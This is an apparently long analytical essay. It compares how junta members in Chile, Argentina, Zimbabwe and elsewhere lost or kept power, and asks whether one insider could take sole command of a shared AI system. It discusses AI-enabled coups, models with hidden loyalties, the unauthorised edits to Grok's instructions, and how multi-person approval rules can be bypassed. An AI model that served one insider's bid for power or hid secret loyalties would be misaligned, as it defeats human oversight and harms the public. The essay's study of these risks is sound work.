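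The study of 32 bodies records what leaders did to their colleagues, but not what colleagues did to leaders. Sudduth and Bell's list of rulers can also help fill this gap. Of the 31 first leaders, at least 11 lost power to people within their own regimes. In Peru, the other three members of the junta deposed its chairman, Ricardo Pérez Godoy, in 1963, after less than eight months. In Nigeria, Ibrahim Babangida helped bring Muhammadu Buhari to power at the end of 1983 and overthrew him in August 1985. Naguib is also among the 11.

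The exact number depends on whether a resignation is counted as voluntary or forced. Sudduth and Bell record al-Bakr's departure as voluntary. They do the same for Khrushchev's in 1964, which Svolik counts as a coup. Their list also includes a second coding for one of the 11, Ramón Castro Jijón of Ecuador, that attributes his fall to protest.

Eleven of 31 is 35 per cent, about twice the 16.5 per cent of key plotters whom leaders purged. The comparison overstates the leader's relative risk, because his record always continues until he loses power, while his partners' records stop when he goes. Still, these figures show no sign that taking the top post made a man safe from his partners.

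### What "often" can mean

The 289 members do not seem to include the leaders themselves. The study of coups lists exactly one person fewer for each of three bodies that both studies cover over the same dates. Adding the 11 leaders to the 15 purged key plotters therefore gives 26 of 122 people, or about one in five, who lost power to a colleague by the end of the first leader's rule. The true figure is probably higher, because this count omits demotions, forced resignations and everything that happened under later leaders.

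The argument that a seizure of power defeats itself assumes that most partners end badly, but none of these counts shows that colleagues purge most of them. A member who escaped a purge may still have fallen with the whole regime, but in that case the danger came from outsiders.

People who help to lead a coup still face a serious risk of being purged. About one key plotter in six lost every position he held because the leader turned on him, even though the records often cover only a few years. Of the 145 founders of the 16 regimes, 34 (23 per cent) were exiled, imprisoned or executed within three years of a purge.

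## What has kept some ruling groups together

In some ruling groups, colleagues continued to restrain their leader for years. But a partner may keep his post without sharing power, either because he has become harmless or because the leader fell before purging him.

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) distinguishes sharing power from sharing its rewards. Ministers in a dictatorship receive salaries, houses, cars and contracts to hand out, but if the leader can take all this back at will, he has only paid them. He shares power only if breaking the bargain would hurt him. Dictatorships rarely have a court or parliament strong enough to punish him, so his colleagues usually need force to hold him to it. A colleague with his own soldiers can defend his position, but he can also use them to take the leader's. A leader therefore has reason to give up real power only when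 his colleagues could punish him for refusing and would probably not overthrow him once they had it. Even then, he may prefer to keep a larger share for a shorter time.

### Councils that expose cheating

Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that councils, parties and legislatures help partners by letting them see what the leader is doing. In their model, a ruler promises his allies a share of the government's income, but only he knows how large the income is. In a bad year there is nothing to share, so he can keep everything in a good year by pretending it was bad. The allies can punish him only by rebelling. To keep him honest, they have to consider rebelling whenever he fails to pay them, so a bad year can destroy the partnership even if he is telling the truth.

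A council that meets regularly and sees the accounts removes this danger. The allies can see that the money really is short and wait for a better year. The partnership then lasts longer and is worth more to the ruler, so he has more to lose by cheating. But the council cannot punish him, and its value depends on whether the allies could still overthrow him.

Suppose that six years in ten are good and that the allies are due 40 per cent of a good year's income. The model then gives the least that next year's income must be worth to the ruler, as a fraction of this year's, for him to keep his word:

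| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Without a council | With a council |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A ruler who values next year's income at 0.87 of this year's is honest in the first row with or without a council. In the second row he is honest only with a council, and in the third he cheats either way.

The chance of a successful rebellion falls as the ruler gains power. If a government needs 60 per cent of the country's power to survive and the ruler has 10, his allies supply the other 50 and outsiders hold 40. A challenger backed by the outsiders needs another 20, or two-fifths of the allies' power. If the ruler has 30, the allies supply only 30, and the challenger needs two-thirds of it. If the ruler has 39, the challenger needs about 95 per cent. Each ally must also guess how good the challenger's offer is, and the more allies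 the challenger needs, the better the offer must look before any of them takes the risk.

The Soviet Politburo fits this well. Its formal rules stayed much the same from the purges of 1936–38 until Stalin's death, but he decided who came to the real meetings, which often took place late at night and left no record. When ill health kept him away from Moscow between 1950 and 1952, the others met without him about forty times a year, with committees and agendas. After his death, the Politburo's regular procedures helped its members notice when a leader was gathering power. In 1957 several of them concluded that Khrushchev meant to get rid of them and tried to remove him first, but they failed and lost their own posts.

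Boix and Svolik's main example of success is Mexico, where generals had fought over the presidency for years. In 1929, after an assassin had killed the president-elect, Álvaro Obregón, the former president Plutarco Calles brought the country's political bosses into a single party. About a quarter of the army revolted and lost. From 1934 presidents served six years, chose their successors and left. No president could build a following that outlasted his term, because he needed the party's officials, unions and state governments, which would soon work for his successor.

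The party did not protect its founder, Calles. He tried to go on directing the government from behind the scenes, and in April 1936 President Lázaro Cárdenas had him put on a plane to the United States. By then Calles had no office or army to fall back on. The arrangement he had built limited how long any man could rule, but it did not guarantee the original partners their places.

Boix and Svolik also compared dictators with and without a legislature. Those with one lasted 8.5 years on average, and those without lasted 6.1. After adjusting for wealth, growth and other differences, they estimated that the risk of a coup was about one-eighth as high where a legislature existed. Some of this difference may arise because dictators who feel safe are more willing to allow a legislature. In the same data, dictators who had come to power by coup or in a civil war tended to close existing legislatures,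 so groups that seize power by force are among the least likely to have one.

### Rebel armies that became the state's army

A force strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that movements that win power through a long rebellion have often solved this problem before they take office. A rebel leader who tries to command everything himself loses battles, so he has to delegate. By the time they win, the leader and his commanders have dealt with one another for years and have some reason to believe each other's promises. They also replace the old state's army with their own, so the leader shares power with men the soldiers already obey.

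Meng and Paine compared African governments from 1960 to 2017 and found that regimes founded by rebels broke down less often and had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. Their leaders were also more likely to appoint someone else as minister of defence, usually a senior figure from the rebellion. Meng and colleagues explain in their review that the minister deals directly with the generals and has a say in their appointments, so he can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to push him out.

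Being defence minister does not by itself protect anyone. Meng and colleagues found that dictatorships around the world had a separate defence minister roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, and many of those ministers were easy to dismiss. In Baghdad, al-Daud lasted thirteen days in the post. A former rebel has a better chance of keeping it because he led the troops before he became their minister.

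*Insurgent Armies*, an article on armies after rebel victories, offers another explanation for the lack of coups. Field commanders are more likely to stay obedient after the war if the movement faced intense threats during it, because they then have less reason to challenge their leaders. If so, the lack of coups may reflect the commanders' obedience more than the leader's willingness to share power, and obedient commanders are not necessarily safe from their leader. In Eritrea, whose rebels won independence after thirty years of war, President Isaias Afwerki jailed eleven senior colleagues in September 2001 for demanding reforms, and no court has ever tried them. They included Petros Solomon, a wartime commander and former foreign minister.

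Zimbabwe fits Meng and Paine's argument better, at least within the ruling party. Robert Mugabe's former guerrilla commanders held top posts in the army throughout his 37 years in power. On 6 November 2017 he dismissed his vice-president and old comrade Emmerson Mnangagwa, whom many of them supported. The army took control of the capital, and Mugabe resigned fifteen days after the dismissal. Joshua Nkomo, by contrast, had led a rival guerrilla movement. He and Mugabe had fought the same enemy but never shared a command. Nkomo joined Mugabe's first cabinet in 1980, and the two movements' fighters then went into one national army. Mugabe expelled him from the cabinet in 1982, and a brigade loyal to Mugabe killed thousands of people in the regions where Nkomo had most support.

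### United and divided groups

In *Power Concentration*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) consider how united the group was before it took power. All its members want the regime to survive, but each also wants more power and resources within it. A leader who wants to drop one member of a united group has to face them all, but if the group is divided into factions, he can bargain with each one separately, and each has to worry that another will accept worse terms.

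Discipline also matters because senior officers who offer the leader loyalty in return for being consulted can deliver it only if their subordinates obey them. Geddes and colleagues explain that in an undisciplined army, a few junior officers may stage their own coup whatever the generals have promised. The leader then gains little by consulting the generals and may prefer to build a guard that answers to him.

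To test this, Geddes and colleagues measured personal rule in each year by recording eight signs of it. Five concern force and appointments: whether the leader personally controls the security services, whether he controls appointments to high office, whether he has created his own paramilitary force, whether he promotes officers for loyalty, and whether he purges officers without trial. Most of these five appear in the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, a later study that uses the same items. The other three concern the ruling party: whether he founded it after taking power, whether he picks its executive committee, and whether that committee only approves his decisions. A statistical model combines the eight signs into a score between 0 and 1.

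Leaders of divided groups took more power for themselves. Meng and colleagues say that some rulers are "born strong" because the people who brought them to power are fragmented. Such supporters are often fragmented when they had no party before the seizure or held low ranks in the army. A colonel who has just helped make another colonel president, for example, may command only his own regiment and have no organisation through which to find allies.

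Ethiopia's Derg, with its 120 junior officers and ordinary soldiers, belongs at the divided end of this range, and the junta that took power in Turkey in 1980 belongs at the united end. Turkey's high command planned the coup, and the chief of the general staff, Kenan Evren, governed with the heads of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie. All five were still in place when an elected government took office in 1983, and the other four then served for six years as President Evren's advisory council.

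The result needs some caution as evidence about betrayal, because purges of officers are one of the eight signs, and a high score may therefore partly record the purges that division is supposed to explain. An existing party does not guarantee restraint. The Iraqi Baath had been an organised party for well over a decade by 1968, and Saddam used its offices to defeat his colleagues.

### Chile's four commanders

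On 11 September 1973 the heads of Chile's armed services overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. Augusto Pinochet led the army, José Toribio Merino the navy, Gustavo Leigh the air force and César Mendoza the national police. Pinochet said at first that they would take turns as head of the junta, but they never did. In June 1974 the junta adopted Decree-Law 527, which gave him executive power, and by the end of the year he was president of the republic.

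In return, Pinochet's partners secured a rule that the junta would keep the power to make laws and use it only by unanimous vote, so any commander could block a law he wanted. Most scholars have nevertheless described Chile as a one-man dictatorship. In their view, Pinochet reduced the junta to approving his decisions and used promotions and retirements to end the careers of possible rivals.

In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros argues that Pinochet never dominated Chile's junta as completely as people thought. He started his research with the usual view but gave it up as he read the regime's own papers, including verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings from 1973 to 1990. Political theorists have long held that a dictator cannot bind himself, because whoever makes a rule can unmake it. Barros answers that this holds for a single ruler, but in Chile no one man had made the rules,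 and because the services had always been separate, none of the commanders could change them alone.

Leigh's case is the hardest to reconcile with this argument. He opposed Pinochet's growing power, and early in 1978 he objected to a national vote that Pinochet had called to endorse his presidency. Pinochet held the vote anyway. In July Leigh told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule. On 24 July the other three members declared him unfit to continue and expelled him. They relied on a provision for replacing a member who could no longer serve, although a unanimity rule would seem to let a member veto his own removal. Most of the air force's generals retired or resigned, and Fernando Matthei, a more junior general who was then minister of health, took command.

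Pinochet could not expel Leigh alone, because he needed Merino and Mendoza to sign. Leigh's aircraft, junta seat and veto all passed to another air force officer, not to Pinochet. In the junta model, a trio is in more danger if one survivor takes over the expelled man's forces. Leigh was neither imprisoned nor exiled, and he lived until 1999.

The veto still had some force after Leigh had gone. Barros finds that the navy and air force commanders defeated Pinochet's attempts to combine executive and legislative power, and that the 1980 constitution was a compromise that settled the dispute. It gave Pinochet another eight-year term, but it left lawmaking with the junta and required a plebiscite at the end of the term on a candidate whom the commanders would choose. To outsiders, it seemed only to prolong his rule.

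They chose Pinochet, and on 5 October 1988 about 55 per cent of voters rejected him. While the government was still holding back the results, Matthei told reporters outside the presidential palace that the opposition had won. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet asked the commanders for emergency powers that night, and they refused. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

Barros argues convincingly that Pinochet's partners could stop him from changing the rules by himself. The minutes are weaker evidence of what the partners feared outside meetings. The veto covered legislation, while Pinochet ran the executive and the army. The rules also protected each service's seat much better than the officer who held it, as Leigh's removal showed.

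### Argentina's three services

Argentina's commanders took power on 24 March 1976 determined not to let one general rule over the rest, as had happened after the military's 1966 coup. Jorge Videla of the army, Emilio Massera of the navy and Orlando Agosti of the air force divided control of the state equally among their services. Each service received two of the eight ministries, and civilians held the other two. The services also shared out provincial governments, state companies and television stations, and each had three officers on a legislative commission. The junta ranked above the president and could dismiss him.

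Argentina's navy had a vote on laws, as Chile's air force did, but it also had ministries, budgets and its own secret prisons. A president who wanted to remove the navy from power would have had to take these back one by one. Commanders also changed as they retired, so no partner's safety depended on keeping his post for life. Videla gave up command of the army in 1978 but remained president until 1981.

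This prevented personal rule and made the presidency insecure. Argentina had four presidents in less than eight years, while Chile had one in sixteen. Videla's successor, Roberto Viola, lasted less than nine months before the junta replaced him with one of its own members, the army commander Leopoldo Galtieri. Galtieri's fellow generals forced him out in June 1982, after Argentina lost the Falklands War. The navy and air force then left the junta for several months in protest at the army's choice of the next president.

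Dividing the state also made it hard to govern, because each service could obstruct the others and none could settle a dispute. By many accounts, Galtieri won the navy's support for his presidency by agreeing to its plan to seize the Falklands. The members of the first junta did not imprison or kill one another. A civilian court sentenced Videla and Massera to life in prison in 1985, after elections had ended military rule.

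### Whether larger groups restrain a leader better

V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, reports that authoritarian regimes with broader and more varied support last longer. Such a regime can survive the loss of a faction, while one that depends on a single small group can collapse when that group deserts it. This finding does not show that having more partners makes a leader easier to stop, because a durable regime may still have a leader whom nobody restrains.

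Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that members of a ruling group who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator, even where he shares power widely. This challenges the assumption that colleagues can coordinate more easily as he shares more power. It agrees with Geddes and colleagues' account of factions, and it implies that adding partners can weaken a group if they have little in common with its existing members.

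Large groups have a further problem even when their members agree. Everyone benefits if somebody stands up to the leader, but whoever does it risks prison or death, so each may wait for another to act. Game theorists call a simple version of this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that one person's resistance is enough to stop the leader, that each colleague gains 10 if he is stopped, and that anyone who resists loses 2. Suppose also that the colleagues all reason alike and none can see what the others will do. With two colleagues, each resists with a probability of 80 per cent, and there is a 4 per cent chance that neither does. With ten, each resists with a probability of only 16 per cent, and the chance that nobody does rises to 17 per cent. In the junta model's stable trio, by contrast, each weaker man knows that the first expulsion will fail without his vote.

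The record of dictatorships since 1946 is consistent with this. Officers have attempted fewer coups against their own regime's leader where the ruling party was strong, and party officials have attempted fewer where the army was strong. Each group may have left it to the other to act against the leader, but the pattern would look much the same if each feared that the other would side with him. Resistance also usually takes more than one person, so a group can be too small as well as too large.

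### What the lasting partners had

The partners who kept restraining a leader each had a force, a following or an office that he could not quickly take away. Pinochet could help remove an air force commander, but he could not replace him with an army general. Mugabe could dismiss Mnangagwa, but not quickly enough to keep the army from reacting. Mexican presidents could not keep control of the party machine after their terms ended. Naguib had the presidency and popular support, and al-Tikriti had a ministry, but neither had troops who would fight to keep him in office when his rivals moved against him.

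Most of these protections existed before the regimes they restrained. Chile and Argentina already had separate navies and air forces before their coups, and Zimbabwe's commanders had built their army during the war. Calles, by contrast, created his party after the fighting, when the strongest generals were dead or defeated, and the party pushed him out within seven years.

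## Whether one insider could take sole command of a shared AI system

When Pinochet and his colleagues expelled Leigh from Chile's junta, they had to give Leigh's seat to another air force officer, because only an air force officer could run the air force. If the aircraft had been autonomous and under Pinochet's sole command, he would not have needed a partner from the air force.

A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of the work that partners and their men have done. An insider with sole command of it could get rid of his partners without first finding people to replace them.

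### What an AI system could take over from partners

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Its example of singular loyalty is a popular president who installs obedient AI systems throughout the government, with only minimal checks on whether his orders are legal. Officials resign in protest, but he continues and replaces human staff with AI.

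A partner's bargaining power usually comes from the people who follow him, so he loses it without them. Zimbabwe's commanders could remove Mugabe for dismissing Mnangagwa because their soldiers obeyed them. If machines that obeyed Mugabe had replaced the soldiers, the commanders would have had nothing to threaten him with.

Exclusive access to powerful AI could decide a quarrel between partners. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson describes how heads of state remove checks on their power through long political manoeuvring against opponents who resist. He argues that powerful AI would give them a big strategic advantage if they could keep similar systems from those opponents. It could also advise a partner on which colleague to isolate first and what to offer the rest. Saddam took eleven years to work this out in practice. Forethought adds that a developer's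 leaders might hide how capable their best system is, so partners without access would not know how strong one of them had become.

Researchers have built simple models that hide a disposition they acquired in training, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the abilities a sophisticated secret loyalty would need. If such loyalties became possible, partners would lose even the ambiguous signs they have in Svolik's theory. Al-Bakr could at least see that Saddam's brother-in-law had become defence minister, but an insider who asked a shared AI system for advice about a colleague they suspected could not tell whether the system was already working for that colleague.

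One partner might not need command of every system. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else already supports the coup. Davidson therefore thinks that controlling a tenth of an army's AI systems could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Partners who had made most of their systems refuse to take sides might help a colleague who had kept control of a few.

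All three developments require AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the Forethought report appeared. The two kinds of loyalty matter most once armies and governments depend on AI. Until then plotters still need people, so a partner could be essential while the group is taking power but no longer needed soon afterwards.

### How much of the work people still do

AI developers are already handing a good deal of their own staff's work to AI. Anthropic's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to an amended filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported the figure in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The same filing shows that in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as the 2024 average.

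Anthropic says Claude also led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The August figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes that developers publish how much of their research and development AI performs.

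These numbers make the staff look more replaceable than they are. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was yet going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). If each engineer contributes 45 times as much code but research is less than twice as fast, writing code was probably not what limited its speed.

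People still make the decisions that matter most for control of the system. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) describes engineers who choose the work, review Claude's changes and decide which to accept. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck.

The reviewers are also the people most likely to notice an unauthorized change. A company that lets AI do the reviewing will work faster but have fewer people who might notice one. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic thinks companies of 100 people could one day do the work of 10,000 or more. A plotter in such a company would have far fewer colleagues to persuade or deceive, though each one who walked out might be harder to replace.

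### What each insider can change

Different people in an AI company usually control different parts of what sole command requires. Developers divide the work in different ways, so the comparison below is only a rough guide:

| Insider | What he can change | What he usually cannot do alone | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Who works on the system, who may use it, and the written rules for its behaviour | The technical work | The staff who carry out his orders, and the board |
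| Head of security | Who can reach the weights and the records of their use | Decide how the system behaves | His deputies, and anyone he locks out |
| People who train the model | How the system behaves | Decide who uses it or where it runs | Colleagues who review their work, and testers |
| People who run the computers | Whether and where the system runs | Make it obey them | Its users, as soon as it stops |

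The chief executive comes closest to controlling the whole system because he can give the others orders. Forethought argues that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and that employees would struggle to prevent this. He might not have to hide anything at first. In one of Forethought's examples, engineers want ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff, and management wins the argument by claiming that the limits would harm productivity.

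A chief executive who wants to exclude his partners has to act through other people, who can refuse or tell someone. This protection for his partners shrinks as AI systems take over those people's work, because he can then give the orders to the systems. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects would be most dangerous after replacing their employees in this way. A chief executive might therefore gain the ability to exclude his partners from one year to the next, with no change in his title.

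Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to the integrity of AI systems, alongside foreign states, terrorist organisations and AI systems with aims of their own. They recommend strict access controls and records that nobody can alter, which a security department would normally run. Forethought wants a developer's security to hold even against its senior executives, so the head of security would have to enforce it against an executive who can dismiss him. If he helped that executive take sole command instead, the other insiders would lose one of their best chances of finding out.

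In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine that "a small group of executives and security team members" could secretly control the most powerful systems. An executive has authority that the security staff lack, and the security staff can limit what the executive's colleagues see.

The people who train the model can affect its behaviour most directly, but a single member of a large team works on only a small part of it. His colleagues may train the system again later, and he does not decide who receives it. The people who run the computers may be able to stop the system, but they can't make it serve them, and they may work for a different company that rents out the chips. Anyone who wanted sole command would still have to deal with them, because a system that a technician can switch off gives its commander little security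 against his partners.

A government official could also exclude the others if he had legal authority over the project. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, the US government appoints Nathan Reeves in 2030 to run a single national AI project. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When the President later tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House, and the generals cannot override them. The government makes the familiar mistake of monitoring his official role but not what he is building.

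### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, includes a group that controls an AI system jointly. In the more hopeful of its two endings, OpenBrain slows down because its best system may be deceiving it. The President then arranges for rival American developers to join the project. An Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, takes charge. Orders that the committee approves outrank those of any one leader, and every member can read the records of how the others have used the AI.

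In *AI 2027*, a few of these people fantasise about taking over the world. Some of those who could act have scruples. Others have none but fear betrayal by the AI or by allies who lose their nerve. They decide to wait for a better opportunity.

A footnote gives the excuses that an executive and the President make to themselves, which let each describe his own bid for power as a defence against the other's. The executive thinks the President may soon order the AI systems to be loyal to him personally, and concludes, "We have to act before he does." The President worries that an unelected chief executive already controls the systems.

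The story ends by discussing who will rule in the long run. The committee holds the real power and mostly doesn't interfere in elections, but this "can't last indefinitely". People would eventually realise how powerful the committee was and demand that it hand control to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to agree or use the AI to end democracy, "possibly after having purged some of its members in power struggles".

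Kokotajlo and his colleagues thus mainly mean instability between the committee and the public, and a purge is only one thing that might happen along the way. In the story, the committee's members don't reach this conclusion themselves. With the AI's help they consider whether there should be safeguards against their own hunger for power, but they mostly avoid answering. The discussion adds that the AI could have foreseen the struggle, so the members would most likely have settled it in 2028, the year superintelligence arrives. By 2030 all of them would probably know whether their hold on power was stable.

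Although this scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, no scenario can show that such a committee would break up. It also leaves unclear whose orders the AI would follow if the committee split, which is the question that would matter most to a nervous member. In one passage, a split keeps the AI from serving only one side, which gives Congress some real influence. In another, ambitious members purge or overrule those who object. The result presumably depends on how large a faction must be before the AI obeys it.

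### Adding an AI to the junta model

The junta model can show what sole command would do to a small group. The trio with powers 3, 4 and 5 lasts because any two members outweigh the third and no pair would be safe. Suppose the three also share an AI system worth 10. While it acts only with everyone's consent, it does not help any of them against the others, and the trio remains stable. If one member gains sole command, his power rises by 10. Three would then have 13 against 9, Four 14 against 8, and Five 15 against 7. In each case, that member rules alone because the other two cannot stop him even by uniting.

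An AI worth less than 10 would also be enough. Five has to gain only a little more than 2 to outweigh his partners, Four a little more than 4, and Three a little more than 6. Smaller gains leave the group intact. If Three's power rises from 3 to 8, he becomes the strongest of the three, but Four and Five still have 9 between them, so the trio is as stable as before. His partners could watch him grow for a long time without seeing any change in how the group behaves, then lose everything once he passes 9 and no longer needs them.

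Four and Five can act just before Three takes everything, if they see it coming. Four would normally refuse to join Five in expelling Three, because Five would expel him next. But if Three, now with a power of 8, is about to take everything, Four will soon lose his share whatever he does. If he stays loyal for one more period, he collects 4/17 of the prize, or about 24 per cent. If he joins Five, he collects 4/9, or about 44 per cent, before Five expels him. He therefore joins, and Five ends up ruling alone.

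An insider close to sole command therefore has a strong reason to hide it. His partners may also break up the group over a false alarm, since Four's reasoning depends only on what he believes about Three.

A single number for the AI's power leaves out who can switch it off. If guards loyal to Five surround the data centre, Three can use the system only as long as Five lets him. The number also leaves out how quickly an insider can lose influence. An insider who loses access to the AI may lose all his influence at once, unlike a dismissed general.

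### When it pays to strike first

In the model, a man who has enough power always succeeds, but a real insider would have to guess his chances. In the following example, whose numbers are illustrative and not estimates, five equal partners jointly control an AI system and one is considering a bid for sole command. If he succeeds, he has everything, valued at 1. If he fails, he has nothing, and if he does not try, he keeps his share. He gains by striking if his chance of success is greater than the value of his share.

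Suppose an insider holds a fifth of the power and would lose it all if he tried to seize the rest and failed. If he values his share at a fifth of sole command, he gains by striking whenever his chance of success is better than 0.2. With ten equal partners, the threshold would be 0.1. But he may value a fifth of the power nearly as much as all of it. If he values it at 0.9 of sole command, he needs a chance better than 0.9, and most plots are less likely to succeed than that.

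Which value is more accurate depends on what he wants. Somebody who mainly wants wealth and safety could get almost all he wants from a fifth of a rich country's resources, but somebody who wants to settle the country's religion or its wars may get very little from one vote in five if the others disagree with him. The higher value also assumes that he can count on keeping his share, which partners without an enforceable agreement cannot do.

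An insider who fears the others has more reason to strike, because waiting is worth less to him. If there is an even chance that a colleague will remove him first, a share worth 0.9 is worth only 0.45 to him. The table gives the chance of success above which he gains by striking. In the last two columns, losing is as bad for him as winning everything would be good, whether his own attempt fails or a colleague moves first.

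| Chance that a colleague removes him first if he waits | Share worth 0.2 | Share worth 0.9 | Share worth 0.2, severe loss | Share worth 0.9, severe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Severe punishment makes a secure partner much more cautious, especially one who values his share at only 0.2. But fear still lowers the threshold. An even chance of betrayal halves it in every column, because a partner who waits may suffer the punishment anyway.

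Small risks of betrayal add up in a larger group. If each of an insider's four partners independently has a 10 per cent chance of removing him, the chance that at least one does is 34 per cent. With nine partners it is 61 per cent. His partners can make the same calculation, so each insider's fear of being removed gives the others more reason to fear him.

In the illustration, the insider chooses once, between striking now and never striking. A real insider can usually wait, and he has less reason to hurry if he expects some warning of a colleague's move. He would also know his chances only roughly. *AI 2027* suggests that a very capable AI might tell the committee that certain ways of keeping power had an extremely low risk of failure. If one partner received a reliable forecast of that kind about a move against his colleagues, even a threshold of 0.95 might not deter him.

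### The unauthorised changes to Grok

Two events at AI companies give some idea of how easily insiders can act alone and how others respond. Neither was a seizure of power, and both happened at ordinary companies whose staff could complain, resign or go to court.

Twice in 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission. The system receives these instructions as text before each conversation, and changing them is much simpler than retraining the model. In February users found a line that told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

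On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's instructions early on the 14th and bypassed its review process. It did not name the person. It promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and have staff monitor the system around the clock.

These changes confirm that one person can alter how a widely used AI system behaves, even where the rules require a colleague's approval. But neither person came close to sole command, because their colleagues kept their own access and could restore the old instructions.

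The public noticed both changes quickly because many people were using Grok and could compare its odd answers. A system that only a few insiders use would not have so many people to notice a change. The May change was also clumsy, since it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. Nobody outside the company can say whether there were subtler changes that users missed.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

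At OpenAI, the insiders who tried to exclude a colleague had the legal authority to do so. On 17 November 2023, four of the six board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had co-founded the company with Altman. The four also removed another founder, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

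Over the weekend the board looked for a new chief executive, while investors and staff pressed it to take Altman back. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered Altman and Brockman jobs. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

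The board had lawfully dismissed a chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, because the staff would not work for the board members responsible. The employees' threat to leave was believable because they had somewhere else to go, and many also stood to lose money because a sale of their shares was pending. Something similar had happened in Egypt in February 1954, when the cavalry officers forced Nasser and his colleagues to take Naguib back.

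Anthropic's rules formally give its employees some of this power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the company's public mission. A chief executive who fell out with the other founders might find it hard to exclude them while employees had a say.

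But employees can also protect a chief executive from his partners, as they did at OpenAI. A popular chief executive who wanted to shut out the other insiders might have the support of most of the staff, at least until they understood what he was doing.

A threat by staff to leave would also be weaker in a company that needed fewer people. If OpenAI's staff had left in 2023, the company would have had a model but very few people able to improve it. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. If it led nearly all of it, a mass resignation there might cause only a few weeks of confusion. For now, the people who choose and review the work could seriously damage the company by leaving.

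### Some insiders, but not any insider

Most insiders could help someone else exclude the rest, but could not take sole command themselves. One engineer can change an AI system's behaviour, as happened at xAI, but colleagues can usually change it back. The people who run the computers can stop the system but not use it. A board member may have a vote but no technical access.

A chief executive might be able to take sole command of a shared AI system if the head of security helped and AI systems did most of the work that employees now see. An official with legal authority over a national project might have a similar opportunity. Neither seems close while people still review what the systems produce, but that could change within a few years if Anthropic's figures keep rising as they did in 2026.

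Even a well-placed chief executive would probably need an accomplice at first, which brings back the commitment problem on a smaller scale. A head of security who had helped to lock out the other partners would know how it was done, so the chief executive would have reason to get rid of him next. The head of security could refuse to help for that reason, as Three refuses to join Four in the junta model. He might also agree but keep some access for himself, leaving the chief executive without sole command.

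## Whether insiders could bind one another to joint control of an AI

Juntas had no court that could punish a partner for breaking his word. Insiders who share an AI system might not need one, because a machine can sometimes be built to make cheating impossible. For example, a bank box that opens only with two keys stops either holder from emptying it alone, even if they don't trust each other.

Insiders could try to build the same protection into an AI system. They could require several people to approve its important actions, split the cryptographic key to it among themselves, or instruct the AI to uphold their agreement.

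### Approval by several people

Under a multi-person approval rule, software blocks a sensitive request, such as copying the weights or retraining the model, until a set number of authorised people approve it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical frontier AI company, based partly on developers' own reports, and assumes that the company already protects its most sensitive assets this way.

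That software needs an administrator, and one who can add approvers can approve their own request through a fake account. People can also bypass the rule, as someone at xAI did in May 2025 by changing Grok's instructions without the required review.

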